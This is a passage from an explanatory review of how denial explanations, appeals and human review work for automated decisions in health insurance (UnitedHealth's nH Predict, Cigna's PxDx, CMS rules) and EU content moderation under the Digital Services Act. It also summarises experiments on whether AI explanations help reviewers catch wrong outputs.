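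In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed over whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs then asked for internal documents. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. It can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict because the magistrate judge did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. The order does not settle whether UnitedHealth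 used the tool to decide coverage.

This distinction makes sense for a contract dispute, because emails and training materials can show who made the decisions and the source code probably cannot. But it also means the plaintiffs could win without anyone learning how accurate nH Predict is. If UnitedHealth promised that a physician would decide and software decided instead, it broke its promise even if every prediction was right.

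The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

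### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system is much simpler. It flags a claim when the code for the treatment does not match the code for the diagnosis. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) summarises a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported that Cigna's doctors approved the resulting denials in large batches without opening patients' files. Over two months they denied more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna has responded that the system reviews bills after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. A lawsuit over PxDx is pending.

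People can understand a rule that compares two codes without a post-hoc explanation method. The rule has no information about why this patient might need an unusual treatment, and a doctor cannot supply that in a second. But because the system is interpretable, its operator can give a precise reason for a denial with almost no effort. If a letter stated that the codes did not match, the patient would at least know to ask her doctor's office whether it had entered the wrong code or could justify the treatment.

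### The federal rule on denial reasons

Since January 2026, a rule from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has required insurers to give the doctor or hospital a specific reason when they deny a prior authorization request, however the request was submitted. The rule applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and plans sold on the federal ACA marketplace. It excludes prescription drugs. Medicare Advantage and Medicaid insurers must also decide ordinary requests within 7 days instead of 14.

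A specific reason for a denial should help most when a document is missing. If the insurer says it has no record of the physical therapy a patient must try before surgery, the doctor can send the record. A specific reason should help less if the software has misread a record the insurer already has, unless the reason identifies that record. If the insurer says only "not medically necessary," the doctor would have to guess what went wrong in either case.

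The same rule requires insurers to publish their approval and denial rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first set, which covers 2025. The large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard (non-urgent) requests, and 67 percent of appeals succeeded. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 denial rate of 7.7 percent and appeal success rate of 80.7 percent, because the two sets measure different things.

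The 2024 figures cover every decision by every Medicare Advantage insurer. The 2025 averages cover only six large insurers, with 69 percent of enrolment, and separate standard requests from urgent ones. The new rule lets insurers publish percentages without the numbers behind them, so KFF had to weight each insurer by its members instead of its requests, which alone can change the average considerably. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8 percent of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2 percent. If each had 100 members, they would together have denied about 25 of 400 requests, or 6.4 percent. Weighting the two rates by members gives 8.5 percent for the same decisions.

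The overturn rate has the same problem, because an insurer with a handful of appeals can count as much as one with thousands. CMS didn't clarify until early 2026 that the figure should combine all levels of appeal, so insurers may not all have calculated it that way.

There is no evidence yet that the duty to give specific reasons has changed appeals. The published metrics cover 2025, before the duty took effect, and insurers do not have to publish figures for 2026 until March 2027. Even then the effect may be hard to see, because better reasons could improve the process in ways that move the overturn rate in opposite directions. They could encourage patients with strong cases to appeal, which would raise the rate. They could also let doctors correct and resubmit incomplete requests, which would lower the rate by removing many appeals that would have succeeded easily. The shorter deadlines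 introduced at the same time could also affect the figures.

The required metrics also omit the share of denials that people appeal, which is needed to calculate the limits described above. An insurer that reports no successful appeals does not have to say whether it received any appeals. In July 2026 CMS published a new template in which it "expects" insurers to include the underlying counts, and it has proposed making them compulsory. Neither the template nor the proposal would separate the figures by type of service. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of AI.

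### Life and property insurance

Outside health insurance, most duties to explain come from state law. Most states have adopted some version of a model act that requires insurers to give a prompt, reasonable and accurate explanation when they deny a claim or offer a compromise settlement. A companion model regulation requires insurers to cite any policy clause they rely on. A homeowner who reads that her policy excludes floods can reply that the water came from a burst pipe. But if software underestimated the damage from photographs, she could not tell from a citation to the policy. She would need the itemised estimate to compare with the room.

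A life insurer more often makes its decisive judgement when someone applies. If it refuses an applicant or charges her more because of a consumer report, such as a prescription history, she has the same rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a refused borrower, so she can dispute a prescription that was never hers. Some states, including California, also require the insurer to give specific reasons for an adverse decision or tell the applicant how to request them.

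People who sue over a denied claim usually have to prove that the insurer owed them the money. Schwarcz explains that courts in almost every state will not compensate a policyholder for unfair handling, however careless, if the insurer reached the right result. Under ordinary contract law, an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay risks little more than having to pay what it owed. Bad-faith law adds penalties, but in many states only if the insurer knew it lacked a reasonable basis for refusing or recklessly ignored that possibility. Schwarcz wants courts to treat automated denials without meaningful human oversight as strong evidence of bad faith. That would help policyholders who can show that nobody read their file but cannot see how the software assessed it.

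### Laws on AI in coverage decisions

Several states have passed laws about AI in health coverage. A California law that took effect in January 2025 lets insurers use AI when reviewing requests, but only a physician or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The software must consider the individual's medical history and circumstances and may not base its result solely on data about a group of patients. In September 2025, Texas banned the use of automated systems to make such denials, wholly or partly.

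These laws would probably not have helped Gene Lokken even if he had lived in either state, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage benefits. The judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth for the same reason. CMS, which sets the federal standard, told insurers in February 2024 that they may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. Mello and colleagues note that the federal standards do not require insurers to have a process for making sure they comply. A patient who receives only a notice that coverage is ending cannot tell whether the insurer complied.

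## Content moderation: statements of reasons and appeals

People whose posts a platform removes have stronger formal rights in the European Union than people refused loans have in the United States. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, the platform must send the user a statement of reasons and reconsider its decision if she complains. She can also take the dispute to an independent body. The strictest rules apply to platforms that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. Reddit joined this group in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

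Suppose a history teacher posts four paragraphs about 1930s propaganda on a platform, with a photo of an old poster. She quotes an antisemitic slogan to explain how it worked. The platform's rules allow people to quote such slogans to criticise them, but the platform removes her post as hate speech within minutes.

### What the statement of reasons contains

Software can flag a post by matching or by prediction, as Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) explain in *Trading nuance for scale?* Matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known banned files, and platforms use it mainly for terrorist and copyrighted material. Prediction uses a classifier to score new material, and platforms may combine it with human review for hate speech. The platform might have removed the teacher's post because the poster was on a list of banned images, or because the slogan triggered a classifier.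 Engineers would have to correct the list in the first case, and retrain the classifier or change its threshold in the second.

Article 17 of the DSA, part of which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, sets out what the teacher's statement of reasons must contain:

- the type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers
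- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post or the platform found it by itself
- any use of automated means to detect the post or to decide what to do with it
- for supposedly illegal content, the law in question and why the content breaks it
- for a supposed breach of the platform's own rules, the rule in question and why the content breaks it
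- how to complain to the platform, go to a dispute body or go to court

Platforms based 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own rules, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The article requires statements to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but it doesn't expressly require the platform to point to a passage. If the teacher reads only that software detected her post and that the post broke the hate speech rule, she can't tell whether the trigger was the slogan, the poster or something in her own commentary. The list also doesn't include the classifier's score, the threshold, or how often the classifier is wrong about posts like hers. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, argues for a stricter reading in its complaint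 against Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), under which a statement must clearly identify the content at issue and give enough detail for the user to understand the key facts behind the decision.

The teacher wrote the input herself and, if she kept a copy, can see all of it, unlike the borrower whose lender misread her pay. But she does not know which part of it was judged to break the rule. If she knew that the slogan triggered the decision, she could reply that she had quoted it to criticise it.

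Even a detailed statement may not show what the software did. Papaevangelou and Votta, following the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen, observe that these statements justify decisions without explaining how the platform made them. A platform can truthfully cite its hate speech rule and quote the slogan even if the classifier reacted mostly to the poster. The teacher could still contest the stated reason, but an engineer who relied on it to find the fault would start in the wrong place.

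### Complaints to the platform

The teacher has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform may not leave the decision on her complaint to software alone. The European Parliament question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* concerned how the Commission enforces that rule.

A human reviewer can correct a misreading only with the relevant context, which often has to come from the user. In October 2025 the European Commission found provisionally that Facebook and Instagram gave people no way to explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta, which owns both, made commitments that became binding on 30 November 2026, and it has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will get a text box to explain their appeals and will be able to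 attach up to three files, as The Brussels Times reported in *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The teacher could use the box to explain why she quoted the slogan.

In February 2026 the European Commission announced that users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal appeals since the Act began to apply, and that platforms had reversed 30 percent of them, almost 50 million. As with insurance denials, this overturn rate does not measure how often the original decisions were wrong.

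The reversal rate also varies widely between companies. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Where the platforms disclosed outcomes, they had decided 45.3 million complaints and at least partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1 percent of them. The rate was 9.6 percent at YouTube, 46.2 percent at TikTok and 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN. Some of the variation may come from how companies count appeals. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reports in *Appeals by Reporters* that it approved 42 percent of users' appeals. A tenth of the appeals were duplicates, and excluding them raises the figure to 47 percent.

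Neither the Commission's announcement nor Maynard's tables include the total number of decisions, but we can roughly estimate the share that users appeal for some platforms. Papaevangelou and Votta counted 235 million statements of reasons from TikTok and 22 million from YouTube over four months from late September 2023. At that rate, TikTok would issue about 353 million in six months and YouTube about 33 million. In the second half of 2025, TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints and YouTube 7.0 million, or about 4 percent and 21 percent of those totals. These shares could be well off, because the statements and complaints were counted almost two years apart and some complaints come from people who wanted someone else's post removed.

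On the same rough figures, the decisions each platform reversed equal about 2 percent of its statements, although TikTok's overturn rate is almost five times YouTube's. The match is partly coincidence, but a platform that receives many weak appeals can have a low overturn rate without making fewer mistakes. YouTube seems to receive many such appeals. Maynard counted 1.5 million suspensions there for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months.

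### Out-of-court disputes and missing evidence

If the platform rejects her complaint, the teacher can take it to one of eleven certified dispute bodies. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that all of them are free for users and that the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. Maynard found only 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

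Published overturn rates for these disputes differ widely. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 the bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. In Maynard's figures for the following six months, 85.5 percent of 7,770 decisions went against the platforms. Maynard suggests that the cases that reach this stage may be stronger, or that platforms may be too lenient with themselves when they review their own decisions. But many of these rulings may not involve any judgement about the post.

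Appeals Centre Europe, a large dispute body, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. About 12,400 were eligible, and the centre decided 10,285 of those by the end of the period. In each eligible case, it asks the platform for the post. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour, which it did 7,378 times. When it could review the content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, an overturn rate of 59 percent.

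The table separates the main types of dispute. The number of default decisions on suspended accounts and the percentages in the last column were calculated from the centre's figures, some of which are rounded.

| Dispute | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions | Overturned, counting defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post removed | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 | about 84% |
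| Post left up after a report | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 | about 75% |
| Account suspended | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 | about 98% |
| All | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 | 88% |

Default decisions raise the overturn rate most where platforms supply the least evidence. The centre disagreed with only about a third of the suspensions it could examine, but users won nearly all suspension disputes when defaults are included. Defaults are less common for posts that platforms left up, probably because the centre can often view the post through the user's link.

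Even the 59 percent figure is of little use for judging cases like the teacher's, because nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. Campaign groups submitted many of these cases. The centre overturned 35 (45 percent) of the 77 hate speech removals it reviewed.

In disputes about suspended accounts, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that allegedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send the text of the user's profile instead. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. YouTube previously told Courthouse News that it withheld content because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun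 to send content.

Without the post, nobody outside the platform can check the decision. A reviewer has to compare the text or image with the rule, and a user's claim that she did nothing wrong doesn't show whether the classifier was faulty, her account was hacked or she is lying. Suspensions are even harder to check, because they may rest on several posts, any of which the platform may have misjudged. A default decision therefore doesn't establish whether the platform was wrong, and engineers can't learn from it which rule or classifier to fix.

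The cases with evidence may not be typical either. Platforms choose which posts to send, and if they mostly send clear violations, the 35 percent overturn rate for suspensions is lower than it would be for all suspensions. If they send whatever is easiest to find, the rate could be too high or too low.

Other dispute bodies have the same difficulty. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) compare the reports of five, including User Rights in Berlin, where some of them work. Among cases where User Rights needed the platform to supply restricted content, it had to decide 66 percent with information missing, and it ruled for the user in nearly all of those. Overall, it ruled against platforms in 84.4 percent of cases, compared with 72.1 percent of cases with a substantive legal review. Eder and colleagues attribute part of the problem to record-keeping,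 because some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems.

Users who win their cases often see no change. At User Rights, users who complained about TikTok got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases, compared with less than 7 percent for Meta's platforms. But some platforms correct their decisions after reading the user's explanation. User Rights forwards this explanation at the start, and in 35.8 percent of its completed cases the platform reversed its decision at that point. The share was over half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. These reversals may include cases the platform didn't think worth contesting, but they suggest that a user's explanation can be as useful for correcting errors as the platform's.

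Sullivan and colleagues, whose partnership works with the platforms that pay for these disputes, object that free access rewards quantity over quality. They cite a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, who had participants play a moderation game with and without an outside dispute process. The process made platforms' decisions more accurate, but unlike under the final Act, rulings were binding and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won. The experiment measured whether errors became less common, but it tested the threat of outside review rather than the content of an explanation.

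The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, prepared for the European Commission and published in November 2026, identifies five problem areas, including the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Meta's new commitments improve its internal complaints system but do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

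### What researchers can see in the public database

Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission. In principle, outsiders can use it to find patterns that no single user could see. Papaevangelou and Votta downloaded 439 million statements from eight large platforms. They found that 99 percent of the decisions applied across the EU or the wider European Economic Area, and that automated detection was associated with faster action. When TikTok acted on content specifically in France, where it relied more on manual detection, the median delay was more than 30 days.

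Researchers have also used the database to find false or incomplete reporting. X stated in its submissions that it moderated everything manually, while its transparency reports described automated tools. In another study that Papaevangelou and Votta cite, Trujillo and colleagues found that X had submitted 466,000 statements for a period in which it reported over 2 million moderation actions elsewhere. Researchers could catch these discrepancies because they could compare two accounts of the same activity.

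Researchers had no comparable way to check whether a removal was right, because the database contains neither the posts nor links to them. A researcher who opened the teacher's entry would find a category such as hate speech, a date and some details about automation. An entry for real antisemitic propaganda could look identical. Leerssen has suggested adding web addresses or other identifiers where possible, which would let researchers re-examine at least the posts that remain online.

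The Act does not require platforms to report the language of a post, a gap that Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) also noted, and none of the eight platforms did so in the data that Papaevangelou and Votta studied. If a classifier misread Slovak far more often than German, the database would give little sign of it. Disputes can reveal such errors because someone has read the posts. The Slovak association digiQ took posts attacking Roma people, migrants and other groups to Appeals Centre Europe, which disagreed with the platforms in 84 percent of the cases it could review. The association chose those posts, so the figure is not an error rate for Slovak, but engineers can use it to decide where to look for errors.

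### Studies of removal explanations on Reddit

Most field research on explanations for removed posts comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators often reply publicly to a post they remove. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The researchers did not assess whether the original removals were justified.

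Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million Reddit moderation messages from 2021 to 2025. They compared messages from bots, from individual moderators and from shared team accounts, sorted the violations by type, and measured features of the wording. They then estimated how likely each user was to have censored herself, meaning that she posted much less afterwards, or to have resisted, meaning that moderators kept removing her posts. Compliance was whatever remained:

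P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

Compliance was highest after messages from bots, 0.045 higher than after messages from individual moderators and 0.078 higher than after messages from team accounts. Bots mostly handle simpler matters, and over half of their messages concerned account requirements, such as a minimum account age. The difference held within each type of violation, but bots may have handled the clearer cases of each type.

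Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, especially when users had posted harmful or illegal content. Messages that gave causes were associated with less resistance overall, and step-by-step reasoning helped with formatting mistakes, which users can easily correct. However, most users had no further posts removed, so the differences in resistance concern a small minority. The researchers also observed existing messages instead of assigning them at random, so moderators may have written longer ones to users who were already difficult.

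None of these outcomes measures error correction. If the teacher posts as often as before and has no further removals, the formulas give her a self-censorship probability of about 0.07 and a resistance probability near zero, so her compliance score is about 0.93. Her score would be the same whether the removal was correct or was a mistake that merely led her to stop quoting historical slogans. If a faulty filter kept removing her legitimate history lessons, the study would count her as resisting. If she posted as often as before and half of her later posts were removed, her compliance score would fall to about 0.47.

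To measure how explanations affect error correction, researchers would need to vary the explanations at random, have independent reviewers judge the removed posts, and count how many wrongful removals users got reversed. They would also have to check that the explanations didn't just produce more appeals against correct decisions.

### The objection that detailed reasons help rule-breakers

A fall in later removals can also mean that people have learned to avoid detection. Zhou and colleagues note that it is unclear whether users who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the rules or found a way around them. The risk of evasion is the main argument against more detailed statements. If a platform tells a scammer that the phrase "guaranteed returns" triggered a removal, he can write "assured profits" next time.

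Vague statements give only limited protection against a determined rule-breaker. Suppose a post contains 64 phrases and exactly one triggers the filter. The scammer can post half of the phrases, see whether the platform removes them, and keep halving the group that contains the trigger. Six test posts are enough to find it, and he can spread them over disposable accounts. The teacher would risk a penalty on her only account with every test. Withholding the passage therefore delays the scammer by a few minutes but may leave the teacher with no practical way to find out which phrase triggered the filter.

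Real filters are harder to probe, since they may respond to combinations of words, to images or to an account's history, and platforms can change them while an attacker is testing them. Delaying an attacker also has some value when a scam earns most of its money in the first few hours. The Act partly allows for this by not requiring a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as mass spam. The objection is stronger for organised hate groups and terrorist propagandists, because that exception doesn't cover them and they have good reason to look for wording that gets past the filters.

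But a platform can give reasons without publishing its filter. Telling the teacher that her slogan broke the hate speech rule does not reveal the classifier's weights or threshold, just as showing a borrower her recorded income does not reveal the scoring formula. In sensitive cases, a platform could give the user a short statement and let a dispute body see more in confidence, much as EU law lets a court examine a credit bureau's trade secrets. Fear of evasion is an even weaker reason to withhold a removed post from the dispute body, because the person who might exploit the post wrote it.

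## Whether explanations help human reviewers catch wrong outputs

An appeal corrects a decision only after the affected person has received it. Many operators also have an employee, such as a loan officer, claims reviewer or moderator, check the system's output before it takes effect. This reviewer can stop errors that nobody outside would have noticed, but not if she spends only about a second on each output, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with claims.

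The main danger is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output that the reviewer would have rejected if working alone. Most experiments simply measure the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines over-reliance that way. This share somewhat overstates the problem, because people sometimes make the same mistake without help. The opposite fault, under-reliance, is rejecting correct outputs. Researchers need to measure both, because a reviewer could avoid over-reliance entirely by rejecting every output.

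### What explanations add to the advice alone

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's advice improves people's decisions only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. People who got an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people who got no help, but only slightly better than people who got the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or a set of similar cases) made no significant difference.

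An average can also hide a rise in over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and explanations lead people to accept four more of the 80 correct outputs and four more of the 20 wrong ones. Their accuracy stays the same, but they miss four more of the AI's errors.

Explanations may work better when people get feedback afterwards on whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. They compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 10 of the studies gave feedback, and none assigned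 it at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

Many reviewers get little such feedback because of selective labels, and a loan officer may wait months or years to learn whether an approved borrower repays.

Explanations written by language models are more fluent than charts of factors, and their effect seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or a text written by a language model. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when they saw the AI's answer. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49 percent.

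The researchers then gave 80 people ten questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT. They picked the questions so that the advice was wrong on four of them. The table shows how each group of 20 did.

| Help given | Accepted correct advice | Replaced wrong advice with the right answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
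| Advice and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and an expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Advice and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations helped people use good advice and correct bad advice, a combination earlier experiments had rarely found. One possible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of the question, whereas they have to redo much of the puzzle to check a description of a visual pattern. Even so, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. Nobody answered the LSAT questions without AI, so it is unknown how many of those errors people would have avoided alone.

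### Earlier experiments with visible models and highlighted words

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested an assumption many researchers had held, that people who could see how a model worked would notice when it went wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple sum that added, for example, $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the prediction. Each participant used a version with either two inputs or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment.

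To test whether people would catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it did not account for how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this price than people who could not. Seeing the workings also made people no better at following the model on ordinary apartments, although those who saw the two-input version could predict its output more accurately than anyone else. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results.

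The workings contained everything needed to spot the mistake, but people had to notice the apartment's odd floor plan first, and the researchers suspected that the numbers distracted them from it. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the workings once again did worse than those who didn't when neither group was warned, but there was no significant difference when both were.

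In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) objected that earlier experiments had used AI systems far more accurate than the participants, so an explanation would look helpful if it merely persuaded people to follow the AI. They therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer LSAT questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words or, for the LSAT, short arguments written by an expert.

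On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw explanatory highlights reached 88 percent. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers think the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that participants learned to distrust it.

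Cohen and colleagues reused the expert arguments from this experiment and found no sign that the arguments made people worse at correcting errors. But each group had only 20 people, compared with about 100 in the earlier experiment, so their more encouraging LSAT results need to be replicated.

### When an answer is cheaper to check than to work out

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that these results are mixed because an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. In their maze example, finding a way through a large maze is slow, but a person can quickly follow a path that is already drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. For that check, it hardly matters whether the path matches how the AI found its answer.

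Even a poor system can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a system that labels only 10 percent of pictures correctly, but whose explanations always let people see whether a label is right. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time alone would accept the correct labels and label the remaining pictures themselves, and so would be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of the time.

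Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including experiments on lending, fraud detection and toxic comments, they did not. In the remaining three, people given explanations did better than either alone, but so did people given only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the studies after their results were public, so the pattern is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

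Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers (over-reliance). The 731 participants had to say which of four exits from a maze was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Showing the AI's path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone. A list of directions ("left, up, right") gave the same path but was tedious to follow and didn't help. When the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

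These explanations exposed errors unusually well because the researchers made every wrong path cross a wall. A real system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. In Fok and Weld's example, a film review opens with praise and ends by calling the film terrible. If an AI highlights the praise and labels the review positive, the label looks convincing to anyone who stops reading there. A moderator could make the same mistake with the history teacher's post by reading a highlighted slogan and skipping the criticism around it.

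Suppose software recommends denying a claim for knee surgery. In one version, the reviewer sees a bar chart in which "treatment history" has the longest bar, followed by "diagnosis" and "age". The chart may be accurate, but she still has to read the policy and the medical file to find out whether the denial is right. In another version, she reads that the policy requires six weeks of physical therapy (clause 4.2) and that the medical file records only two (entry for 3 March). She opens the entry and sees that it is a progress note, written when the patient was two weeks into an eight-week course. She can catch the error in a couple of minutes without knowing anything about the model.

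The citation doesn't make every error easy to find. Even if the 3 March entry did describe a course that ended after two weeks, the patient might have completed another course at a different clinic, and the reviewer would discover that only by searching the rest of the file. Fok and Weld note the same limit in mazes, where a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

An explanation can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 lay people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict, and some participants also got a written explanation. Of those without an explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one. Participants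 used 36 percent of the wrong verdicts, and explanations made no significant difference to that rate. Since everyone had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

People seem more likely to check evidence when it is on the same screen as the verdict. When documents were displayed that way, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on linked sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Links may still have some effect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

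In lending, a reviewer can verify only part of the decision. A loan officer can compare a recorded income with a payslip and catch weekly pay entered as monthly pay, but no document shows whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld point out that two applicants with identical files may get the same prediction, and then one may repay while the other defaults. It makes little sense to call the officer's trust in the system appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld would judge her by whether she followed the system when it was more likely than she was to be right.

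### Asking for the reviewer's judgment first

People may anchor less on an AI's answer if they decide before they see it. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to price all the apartments before introducing the model. This time, people who saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who did not. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people within one experiment to estimate before or after seeing the model's answer.

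Making people think before they accept advice takes time and can also lead them to reject correct advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", which includes measures such as making users wait for the explanation. These measures reduced people's acceptance of both wrong and correct advice. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an operator that chose its software by staff satisfaction might pick a less effective design.

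Having reviewers judge every claim first could take a claims department much more time. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to judge a claim from scratch and two minutes to check a cited clause and record entry. Sixty claims would take her 20 hours if she judged each one first, and two hours if she only checked the citations. Judging a random tenth of them first would take just under four hours in total. This would give the insurer an estimate of how often its software is wrong, but it would not protect the other 54 claimants.

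Checking an output is more worthwhile when errors are common. A check that would reveal an error is worth making if the share of outputs that are wrong, multiplied by the value of catching an error, exceeds the cost of the check. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and one claim in 50 is wrong, a two-minute check is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than $100, and a 20-minute check only if it is worth more than $1,000. The AI was wrong in 16 to 50 percent of cases in the experiments by Bansal, Cohen, Vasconcelos, Warren and their colleagues. Reviewers of a more accurate system have less reason to check any one output, and may miss a larger share of its errors.

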